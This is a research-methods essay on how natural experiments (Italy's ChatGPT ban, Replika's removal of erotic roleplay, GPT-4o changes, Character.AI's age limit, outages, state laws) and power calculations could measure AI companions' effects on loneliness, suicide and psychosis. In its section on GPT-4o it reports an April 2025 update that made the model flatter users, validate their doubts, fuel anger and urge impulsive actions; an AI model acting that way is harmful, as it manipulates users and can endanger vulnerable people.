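Comparing countries by their access to chatbots is the most obvious approach but probably the least useful. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Iran, but Russia was at war, China was ending its pandemic restrictions and Iran had mass protests, so none of them is a good comparison for Germany. People there could also get around the restrictions or use local chatbots. Later products reached similar countries at different times. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Britain in March 2023 and to the European Union that July, but anyone in France who wanted a chatbot in May could already use ChatGPT, so the delay probably made little difference to how many people confided in one.

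When a source of variation hardly changes use, even a small bias seriously distorts the estimated effect, so the size of the change matters as much as whether its cause was accidental. Suppose suicide rates in two regions diverge by 0.1 per 100,000 for reasons unrelated to companions. If a launch raised companion use by five percentage points more in one region than in the other, this divergence would distort the estimated effect by 0.02 per 100,000 for each percentage point of use. If the launch raised use by only half a point more, the distortion would be 0.2, ten times as large.

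Language support is more promising because it can differ within a country. Early chatbots were much better in English than in languages with less text online, and clumsy phrasing probably does more harm in a conversation about grief than in a request for a recipe. If a company added a voice companion in French a year before adding one in Dutch, a researcher could compare French-speaking and Dutch-speaking Belgians, who share a national government. The two communities have different suicide rates, but the place effects would account for that.

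Many people who speak a smaller language also speak English, though, and the young people most likely to use companions often speak it best. Language support also tends to improve gradually and in many languages at once, so there is no clear starting date. The communities where a new model makes the largest difference may be too small, or may keep too few records, to detect a change in suicide. Language support would be more useful for studying loneliness, if surveys had asked about loneliness before the support improved.

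Bundling, in which a company adds a chatbot to an app that people already use, seems the best of these candidates. In April 2023, Snapchat began giving all its users a chatbot called My AI at the top of their list of conversations, so teenagers got access to it whether or not they were lonely or looking for a companion. Meta added its own assistant to WhatsApp in the European Union in March 2025, well after it had done so in the United States. Both chatbots appeared where people talk to their friends, which makes companion use more likely than it would be in a word processor.

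Snapchat gave users everywhere its chatbot, My AI, at about the same time in April 2023, so researchers would have to compare regions by how popular the app already was. They could check whether loneliness or self-harm changed more after the release in regions where a larger share of teenagers used Snapchat in 2022. That share cannot reflect interest in the chatbot because it was measured before the release. But regions where Snapchat is popular may also have been more exposed to other changes in social media. To test for this, researchers could look at young people in the same regions who mostly used a messaging app without a chatbot. If loneliness or self-harm changed just as much among them, My AI would be an unlikely cause, unless its effect had spread to them from friends who used it.

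The more basic uncertainty is whether bundling changes companion use enough to study. Many people may ask a new assistant one question and never open it again. Snap and Meta know how many people kept talking to their assistants, at what hours and in which regions. Researchers could use those figures to decide whether a study is worthwhile before requesting health records.

ChatGPT's arrival at universities more closely resembles Facebook's early spread. In 2025, California State University began giving more than 460,000 students a version of ChatGPT made for education, and other universities have signed similar agreements on different dates. Student health surveys already exist, so researchers could repeat the Facebook study almost exactly, but with estimators that allow for staggered starts. However, these students could already use ChatGPT for free, and a university account might make them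 less willing to discuss anything private. A null result would show that university licences did little harm, but it would provide almost no evidence about companions unless the students had begun to use ChatGPT for company.

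## Using bans, outages and product changes

Chatbots reached most places at the same time, but governments and companies have since suddenly removed or changed some of them. People choose when to start using a companion, often at a bad moment in their lives, but they don't control the timing of these changes, such as the loss of access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a sudden loss therefore allows a more precise estimate than gradual adoption, because it affects all users at once, whatever their skill or motivation. A sudden loss also leaves less time for changes in other factors, such as unemployment and the drug supply, which can shift a lot over three years of rising adoption but hardly at all in a week.

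However, a withdrawal shows only how losing a chatbot affects people who already use it, not how they would be if they had never started. Losing access for a few weeks will not undo effects that took years to build up, such as lost friendships.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there until 28 April. Before the ban ended, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian software developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

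The study compared users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The 50% figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for other users.

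The two economists later replaced this draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They found that output fell by 6.4% overall and, in contrast to the earlier result for beginners, by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users.

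So estimates of the same ban's effect include a fall by half, no change and a fall of 6%. The researchers chose different comparison countries, periods and measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly looked at whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people produced in a week. Both results for beginners could be right, but anyone who read only one of these studies would be far too confident. Beginners' output did not fully recover in the four weeks after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues suggest a lasting disruption, but the same pattern would appear if Italian beginners were falling behind the French and Portuguese for a reason unrelated to the ban.

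### A legal ban is not the same as lost access

Many Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of VPNs by analysing only the first week, and got similar results. They assumed few people had a VPN that early, but this is doubtful because Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues also write that no other general-purpose chatbot was publicly available, but people in Italy could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

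If 5% of people used a chatbot before a ban and 3% still use it through a VPN, the ban has removed access for only two users in five. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the change in the outcome by the fall in use, if they know how large the fall was. They also need to know who lost access. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night has more reason to install a VPN than someone who has used it twice for recipes, so a ban may mostly cut off light users.

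A ban can also affect people who never lose access. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could have fallen even if every employee had kept access through a VPN.

A mental health version of these studies would need usage records that show how many people stopped talking to a chatbot, and health records that give the date of each event instead of the date it was registered. It would also need far more events than Italy's ban could supply. Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or about 300 in four weeks, and chance alone can move the four-week count by about 35 in either direction. If 1% of Italians had relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, we would expect them to account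 for about three of the 300 deaths, and doubling their risk would add about three more.

At 27 new cases per 100,000 adults a year, Italy would have about 1,000 first episodes of psychosis in four weeks, perhaps ten of them among those users. Doctors might not diagnose many of the ten until a year or more later. Calls to crisis lines and emergency visits for self-harm would be more practical outcomes because they are common and have exact dates. Researchers could also study loneliness, but only if a survey was already measuring it when the ban began.

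### Candidate events at AI companies

Companies have changed their products more often than governments have banned them.

| Event | Who was affected | Possible comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic roleplay in early February 2023 and let earlier users restore it from 24 March | Replika users worldwide | Users of other companion apps | Age checks; Italy's order against Replika |
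| OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering on 24–25 April 2025 and began reversing this on 28 April | ChatGPT users worldwide | People in OpenAI's test before the release | ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations |
| OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users, and retired it on 13 February 2026 | People who preferred GPT-4o | ChatGPT users who preferred other models | The release of GPT-5; other models retired on the same day |
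| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025 | Users under 18 who gave their real age | Users who had just turned 18 | Other new limits on teenagers' technology |
| ChatGPT outages, usually lasting hours | Anyone trying to use it | The same hours on earlier days | Sometimes unusually heavy demand |

### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, the same Italian authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. Luka, Replika's parent company, removed erotic roleplay everywhere, so researchers can't use Austrian or French users as an unaffected comparison group for Italians. *Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that Luka's chief executive later acknowledged that the companions' personalities had changed too.

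*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. The share of negative posts also rose. It had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the increase.

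However, the number of posts per day quadrupled. Many people probably came to the forums to complain, and some of them may have been just as unhappy in January without writing about it. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this study cannot establish causation. They read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects and found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. In 32 of those, the users blamed changes to Replika. This is good evidence that the change upset people, but it doesn't show what share of Replika's users became ill.

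Luka's partial reversal allows a better comparison, which researchers could still make. The company let people restore the old version only if they had joined before 1 February. Someone who signed up on 30 January was probably much like someone who signed up on 2 February, but only the first could get erotic roleplay back. With Luka's help, researchers could compare how long the two groups kept using the app and how they felt. They could not compare suicides, because there would be too few. At the US rate, there would be only about 29 suicides a month among all 2.5 million of Replika's active users, and very few of those users had joined within days of the cutoff.

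### Two changes to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, so users could not prepare for it or choose it because of how they felt. In these respects it was a good natural experiment.

But the update lasted only about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 550 of them would die by suicide in four days even without the update. If the update raised their risk by a tenth, it would cause about 55 more deaths, among some 8,000 suicides worldwide in the same period.

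OpenAI could learn more from its own records. Before the release, it had A/B tested the update on a small number of users. Companies usually choose who gets the new version in such tests at random. If OpenAI kept the data, it could check whether those users later expressed more delusional beliefs than users with the old version. That would be much better evidence than the cluster of case reports from that spring. OpenAI also restored the old version to free users before paying ones, but the gap was probably too short to be useful.

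GPT-4o's original release is another candidate. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the model came out. Public concern about such use came later, so growing awareness probably doesn't explain the rise. But OpenAI also made GPT-4o available to free users, so the people using ChatGPT may have changed along with the model.

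OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 with little warning. Paying subscribers soon got it back, so a researcher might compare them with free users. But free users who missed GPT-4o badly enough could subscribe, which would move the most attached users into the subscriber group.

The final retirement had the opposite problem, because OpenAI (2026) announced it on 29 January, two weeks ahead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people preparing replacements, which they could do because OpenAI still offered the model to software developers. Others may have started grieving when they read the announcement. A study that used early February as its baseline would miss this part of the effect. The period afterwards was not stable either, because OpenAI removed another group of models on 11 March, according to its *Retiring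 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If 400 million people used ChatGPT each day, 400,000 of them chose GPT-4o. At the US rate, four or five of these users would die by suicide in a month.

These users could also switch to other models. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o and two later models on 14 scripted emotional conversations and had an AI system score the replies out of ten. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. If self-harm fell after users switched from GPT-4o to newer models, this might show that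 the newer models were safer than GPT-4o, but not that any of them was safer than no chatbot.

### Character.AI's age limit and its app reviews

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age checks as weak and easy to avoid with a false birth date. Researchers would therefore first have to find out how many teenagers stopped having these conversations.

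The age limit does provide a good comparison, because young people who had recently turned 18 by 25 November 2025 could keep chatting, while otherwise similar people a few months younger could not. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as a move to adult mental health services, so they should check whether a similar gap existed between the same age groups in November 2024. Comparing all teenagers with all adults would be riskier, because other changes around that time affected teenagers but not adults. Australia, for example, barred under-16s from social media accounts on 10 December, two weeks after Character.AI's limit took effect.

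About 2.1 million Americans turn 18 in half a year. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 17 or 18 of them would die by suicide each month. If a tenth of the group used Character.AI, fewer than two of those monthly deaths would be among its users. Emergency visits for self-harm are far more common at this age and would give the study a better chance of detecting an effect.

In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) studied earlier updates to Character.AI. They linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the app, written between May 2023 and September 2025, to the version available at the time. They counted a version as a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Negative reviews mostly concerned content filters, login problems, advertising, technical faults and declining conversation quality. A small number mentioned addiction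 or mental health. Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more angry and sad language than those of other versions.

The threshold of 0.3 stars is about the average change from one version to the next, so chance may explain many of the shocks. If two equally good versions have 50 reviews each and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time. A company can also change the AI model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, so the version number does not reliably show which model people were talking to.

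Munira and Manikonda acknowledge that reviewers may not represent other users. Most people never write a review, and someone who has stopped sleeping because of a chatbot may give it five stars. Ratings can even fall when a product becomes safer. An update that stopped characters from joining in roleplay about self-harm might protect some users and still bring many one-star reviews about censorship. Reviews are useful for finding out when a product changed noticeably, and researchers could then check health records from around those dates.

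### Outages

Economists have used outages to study how investors rely on ChatGPT. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He identified 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days to remove the usual daily pattern. Singapore Management University reports that a similar study by its researchers found trading volume roughly 10% below average during outages.

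The same method could show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a crisis line. Suppose that a line normally receives 800 contacts an hour and that ChatGPT is down for a total of 42 hours. The line would normally receive 33,600 contacts in that time. A 5% increase would add 1,680, well above the 360 or so that chance could easily produce. Over the same 42 hours, about 235 suicides would be expected in the United States. A 5% change would be about 12 deaths, too few to distinguish from random differences of about 30.

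A rise in contacts would not show whether the line or the chatbot helps people more. Outages may also follow a surge in demand, for example after a popular release, when the people online may be unusual. The effects of a two-hour outage probably reflect frustration more than the loss of a relationship. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of an outage in December 2024 and describes both emotional attachment and practical reliance, but people who post during an outage are probably those who mind it most.

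Companies could make product changes much more informative by introducing them in different places at different times. The petition website Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) therefore used Australian petitions as a comparison. A companion company could create a similar comparison by releasing a more cautious model one country at a time, and choosing the order by lottery would make the release a randomized experiment.

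### Age limits and state laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users that the companion is not human at least every three hours in a long conversation. California requires reminders to take a break, at the same interval, for users the company knows are minors. As other states adopt such laws on different dates, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare states that have them with states that do not yet.

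These laws change the product but leave people free to use it, so researchers first need to establish whether chatbots behave differently in different states. A company may find it easier to ship one version to the whole country. Users in Ohio would then get the same protections as users in California, and a comparison of the two states would show no effect even if the protections saved lives. Researchers could check by opening test accounts in several states each month and sending the same messages from each.

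Companies may also change their products early. California's governor signed the law in October 2025, more than two months before it took effect, and OpenAI had already introduced parental controls in September, after a family sued it over their son's suicide. If companies made most of their changes in the autumn, a study that compared December with January would find little difference. Test accounts would help here too, because researchers could use them to find out when the chatbots' replies changed.

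Users can also switch to another product. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and at least one therapy app stopped serving people there, but they could still talk to ChatGPT about their problems. If companion app users similarly switched to general-purpose assistants, a law could look effective in a companion company's records without reducing the total time people spend confiding in chatbots. A health study would measure the combined effect of leaving the app and using the replacement, which is appropriate for evaluating the law but doesn't isolate the app's effect.

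States do not pass laws at random, either. A legislature may act after a year when the teenage suicide rate was unusually high, and the rate would then probably fall the next year with or without a law. States that regulate chatbots may also restrict other technology. New York banned smartphones during the school day from September 2025, two months before its AI companion law took effect, so a study of New York's teenagers could easily attribute the effect of one policy to the other. Studying more states would help, since they are unlikely to all adopt both policies in the same order. But a state that adopts a law in 2027 will regulate different chatbots from those New York regulated in 2025.

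Age limits are more promising than reminders because they can remove access altogether, but they may also remove a source of support. Some users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) supported protecting minors from sexual content but objected that many teenagers used companion apps for comfort and to get through hard moments.

### Why losing a companion is not adoption in reverse

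If a medicine lowers blood pressure by ten points, we might expect blood pressure to rise by ten points when the patient stops taking it. Withdrawing a companion is different because the loss is itself an event in the user's life:

*change after withdrawal = −(effect of current use) + effect of the loss + effect of whatever replaces the chatbot*

The second term can be large. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a user who had lost GPT-4o wrote of being "in full grief mode" and regretted not being able to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. These quotes come from people upset enough to post, but De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The users rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite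 brand.

The way a company withdraws a companion matters too, so two withdrawals of the same product could have different effects. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, companion users imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. Their average mourning score was 51, but it was 39 among those who were told they could go back to the old version. It was 8 among people whose imagined companion had not changed and who had no such option. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found that notice periods and the readiness of replacements were among the main themes in posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

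Starting to use a companion involves no comparable shock. De Freitas describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. But three weeks is a short time to form a bond, and people assigned to use a companion may never have become attached to it.

Suppose a group of people would have had an average loneliness score of 4.5 if they had never used a companion. After two years of using one, they score 5.0 because they see less of their friends, so the companion has raised their loneliness by 0.5. Then the company shuts down the app. A month later they score 5.5, because they are grieving and have not yet reconnected with their friends. A researcher who measures the change over that month will find that losing the companion raised loneliness by 0.5, and may wrongly conclude that having it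 had lowered loneliness by 0.5. If the score falls to 4.6 after a year, a longer study would get the direction of the companion's effect right.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. The volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' trial became less lonely during two weeks without AI, but most had used it for practical tasks, and they knew they would get it back. We can learn little from their result about someone who permanently loses a companion they talk to every night.

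For the same reason, evidence that people suffer when a companion disappears does not show that it was good for them. It does suggest that a government ban could harm current users, even if they would have been better off never starting. To measure the effect of adoption, researchers should look for events that stop new people from joining without affecting existing users. If a regulator ordered a companion app to stop accepting new users in one country for a year, researchers could compare people who tried to sign up there with people who signed up elsewhere, and neither group would have lost a companion.

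## How large an effect must be to be detected

A natural experiment free of confounding can still miss a real effect on suicide or psychosis because these outcomes are rare. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers can calculate it before they collect data.

### From users' risk to the national rate

Suppose that 5% of people use AI companions heavily and that this raises their risk of suicide by 20%. The national rate then rises by

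*proportional rise = p × (R − 1)*

where *p* is the share of heavy users (0.05) and *R* is their risk divided by the risk they would have had without companions (1.2). The rise is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, which already include any that companions cause. The 49,000 are therefore 101% of what the number would have been, and companions account for 49,000 × 0.01/1.01, or about 485 deaths.

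The formula leaves out spillovers and assumes heavy users would otherwise have average risk. If companions attract people whose risk is already twice the average, the same 20% increase adds 2% to the national rate, or about 960 deaths.

### Chance variation in the yearly count

If suicides occur independently, the yearly number varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, which is about 221 for 49,000 deaths. Chance affects both years in a comparison, so the standard error of the difference between two such years is √2 × 221, or about 313.

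Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the estimate below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. That is 2.8 × 313, or about 876 deaths. For any yearly count *N*,

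*smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(2N) events, or 2.8 × √(2/N) as a share of N*

For suicide, the smallest change that comparing one year with another can detect with 80% power is 1.8%, nearly twice the 1% we are looking for. Heavy users' risk would have to be 36% higher to produce a change that large, rather than the 20% that would produce a 1% change. Detecting a 1% change would take more than three years of deaths on each side of the comparison.

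But the suicide rate also changes for real reasons. According to Warren and Battle, the age-adjusted rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in both 2018 and 2022 and 13.7 in 2024. The 3% fall between 2023 and 2024 alone was three times the effect in the example. If such changes have a standard deviation of *s*, as a share of the rate, the formula becomes

*smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(2/N + s²)*

With *s* at 2%, the smallest detectable change is 5.9%, and heavy users' risk would have to more than double to produce it. Studying a larger country would hardly help, because the smallest detectable change would still be 5.6% even with an unlimited number of deaths.

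A researcher who ignores the real changes between years will also find effects that do not exist. Even if companions had no effect, more than half the time the difference between two years would exceed 614 deaths, the significance threshold that accounts only for chance.

Suicides may not be fully independent either. If one suicide makes others more likely, yearly counts will vary more than the square-root rule predicts. Such contagion could explain the pattern that Tiwari and colleagues found among counties with strong Facebook ties.

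### First episodes of psychosis

A region of one million people might have 250 first episodes of psychosis a year. The standard deviation of that count is about 16, the standard error of the difference between two years is 22, and the smallest detectable change is 63 episodes, or 25%. If 5% of people were heavy users, their risk would have to be six times as high as everyone else's to produce a change that large.

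The figure of 250 is realistic, but actual numbers vary a lot. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, but only for ages 18 to 64. A million people of that age would have 266 new cases a year. A region of one million people of all ages might have only about 600,000 in that age range and 160 cases, so the smallest detectable change would be 31%. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found a rate of 31.2 per 100,000 in rural eastern England, where the median age of patients was under 24.

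In south-east London the rate was much higher and was also rising. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports a 28% increase, from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000, over about ten years ending in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. That increase is slightly larger than the smallest change we could detect in our region, so a regional study needs a comparison region even to detect a very large effect.

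Combining regions reduces relative chance variation. The Nordic countries have about 28 million people, so at the same rate of 250 per million they would have 7,000 first episodes a year, and the smallest detectable change would be 4.7%. Heavy users' risk would still have to nearly double to produce a change that large.

### Why loneliness is easier to detect

In the Pew survey from 2024, 16% of American adults said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time. If heavy companion use raised this risk by 20%, as in the suicide example, 19.2% of heavy users would feel this way. A survey of 25,000 people, including 1,250 heavy users, would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same 25,000 people would have three or four suicides a year, too few to detect a 20% increase in suicide risk.

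A larger sample does not help show what caused a difference. The gap of 22 percentage points in CRÉDOC's French data is about seven times the difference in this example. A sample of 25,000 would measure that gap very precisely, but its cause would be just as unclear.

Small changes in how people answer also matter more in large surveys. With 100,000 respondents a year, researchers could detect a change of about half a percentage point in the national share of lonely people. The measured share would fall by that much if one person in 200 stopped reporting a lack of companionship because they now counted their chatbot as company.

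Sample size remains a problem when looking for the effect in national trends. An increase of 3.2 percentage points among 5% of people raises the national share by only 0.16 points, and detecting this would take more than 800,000 respondents in each of two years.

### Fifty states are at most fifty observations

A comparison between states covers millions of people, but its precision depends mainly on the number of states. Everyone in Ohio shares the same economy, laws and drug supply, so if something unrelated to chatbots raises suicide there, the effect is averaged out by including more states rather than more Ohioans, as long as the states' suicide rates do not all change together.

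In *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) calculate the best possible case, in which a lottery assigns a policy to 25 of the 50 states. The study could detect only effects above 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome across states, because the same multiplier gives 2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.79. If researchers estimated the effect separately for two kinds of state, such as rural and urban ones, each estimate would compare 12 or 13 states with the policy to 12 or 13 without it, and the effect would have to exceed about 1.2 standard deviations.

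For changes in suicide rates, we can separate the two sources of variation:

*smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2(B + C)/k)*

Here *k* is the number of states in each group, *B* is the variance between states in the real change, and *C* is the variance that chance adds to each state's change. If each state has six million people and 14 suicides per 100,000, then *C* is 0.47 when one year is compared with another. If the real changes have a standard deviation of 0.7 per 100,000, then *B* is 0.49. With 25 states in each group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.77 per 100,000, or 5.5% of the suicide rate. This difference would fall only to 0.58 if every state had ten times as many people, but to 0.24 if there were ten times as many states instead.

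The effect of companions would probably be much smaller. If 8% of people were heavy users in one group of states and 4% in the other, and heavy users had a 20% higher risk of suicide than other people, the two groups' suicide rates would differ by 0.8%, or 0.11 per 100,000.

Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, tested such comparisons on each state's real opioid death rates from 1999 to 2016. They assigned an imaginary law to randomly chosen states, added a known effect to the years after it, and checked whether common statistical models detected the effect. They repeated this 5,000 times for each set of conditions. When the law changed deaths by 5%, linear models correctly detected it only 4% to 11% of the time. Even when it changed deaths by 25% in 30 states, the usual difference-in-differences model, weighted by population,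 detected it only 27% of the time. A model that predicted each year's deaths from the previous year's detected it 73% of the time.

The researchers chose the states for the imaginary laws at random, so the laws could not have been confounded. Even when the laws had no effect, the usual model produced a statistically significant one up to 67% of the time, because it treated repeated measurements of the same state as independent. The standard correction reduced these false positives to between 9% and 17% when at least five states had the law, still well above the intended 5%. Tiwari and colleagues also use this correction, to allow for correlation between counties in the same state.

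Suicide may be easier to study than opioid deaths, which rose very unevenly during those years. But *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) got similar results for firearm deaths, an outcome closer to suicide because more than half of American suicides involve a firearm. Most of the models it tested had only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year nationally, twice as many as in our example.

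A study of a single state is even weaker. *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* (Schell, Smart and Morral) advises researchers to treat such studies as exploratory. That advice would apply to any study comparing New York with other states after New York's AI companion law took effect.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

If a study has low power, its estimate can be significant only if chance makes the effect look larger than it is. In the comparison of two national counts, with chance as the only source of variation, the true effect was 485 deaths, but an estimate had to reach 614 to be significant. Every significant estimate of an increase would therefore be at least 27% too high, and the average would be about 820 deaths, 1.7 times the true effect.

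Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating this exaggeration and the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Their example is a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This difference of eight percentage points was significant, but known influences on the sex of babies typically change the share of girls by about one point or less. The standard error was 3.3 points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would on average be eight times the true size and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

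The same method gives these results for the suicide examples:

| Comparison | True effect in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A study with adequate power | 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost never |
| Two national years, chance only | 1.55 | 34% | 1.7 times | Almost never |
| Two national years, with real changes of 2% | 0.47 | 8% | 5 times | 10% |
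| 25 states against 25 | 0.4 | 7% | 6 times | 13% |

In the comparison of states, companions raise the suicide rate in the high-use group by 0.11 per 100,000. Of every 100 statistically significant results, about 13 would wrongly indicate that companions prevent suicide, and the other 87 would greatly overstate the harm. Someone who reads only the significant studies could therefore be misled about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

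An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a small trial in which a drug seems to cut risk by 35% when the true figure is 8%. The researchers use the inflated figure to plan a larger trial, decide that 500 patients will be enough, and find no effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so even a 1.7-fold exaggeration leads to a follow-up study about a third as large as it should be.

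All of these calculations require a guess about the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that this guess should come from evidence outside the study, but there is hardly any for companions and suicide. Researchers can at least calculate the power for several plausible effects. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that such calculations do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size, and correcting published estimates for exaggeration. Setting a minimum would be useful here because researchers would have to decide in advance how many deaths would matter, though it would not make a weak study more precise.

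### Reading a null result

American suicides went from 48,824 in 2024 to a provisional 48,789 in 2025, a fall of 35. With chance as the only source of error, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 647 fewer deaths to 577 more, or from −1.3% to +1.2%. If the share of people who use AI companions heavily grew by one percentage point between the two years, this interval is compatible with companions having more than doubled the new users' suicide risk, or with their having eliminated it, which would have reduced the total by about 1%. The small change in the total therefore rules out almost nothing about the effect on users, and it would rule out even less if we allowed for real changes in the suicide rate from other causes.

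To interpret a null result, we should take the largest harm and the largest benefit inside the interval and divide each by the difference in the share of users. The result is reassuring only if the interval excludes every effect we would care about. The null result for 988 came closer to this standard, because it excluded even modest short-run reductions from additional local capacity.

Large randomised trials can also give imprecise null results. The Incidental Economist's *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)* discusses a trial of public health insurance in Oregon that found no significant improvement in physical health. The trial had 12,229 participants, but its interval for high blood pressure ran from a 44% reduction to a 28% increase, so it did not rule out large effects, although some commentators thought it did. Many people did not end up with the insurance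 status they were assigned, which made the estimates much less precise. A study of a chatbot ban has the same problem if most users keep access. If the ban stops only a quarter of them, the interval for the effect of stopping is four times as wide as the interval for the effect of the ban.

Ruling out a small effect also takes more data than detecting one. Researchers need about 157,000 suicides on each side of a comparison for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change. If the true effect is zero, they need about 210,000 on each side for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls between −1% and +1%. That is more than four years of American suicides before and after, and the chatbots will have changed by then. The interval also accounts only for random error, so a confounder could hide a real effect even in a very precise study.

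### Studying the groups that use companions most

An effect is easier to detect in a group where many people use companions, because fewer non-users dilute it. According to Warren and Battle, Americans aged 18 to 34 had 16.5 suicides per 100,000 in 2024, or about 12,500 deaths. Suppose that 20% of them were heavy users and that heavy use raised their risk by 20%. The group's suicide rate would then rise by 4%, and the smallest change detectable above chance would be 3.5%. The power to detect the rise would be nearly 90%, compared with 34% for the whole country. With real yearly changes of 2%, the power would fall to about 40% for this group and 8% for the whole country.

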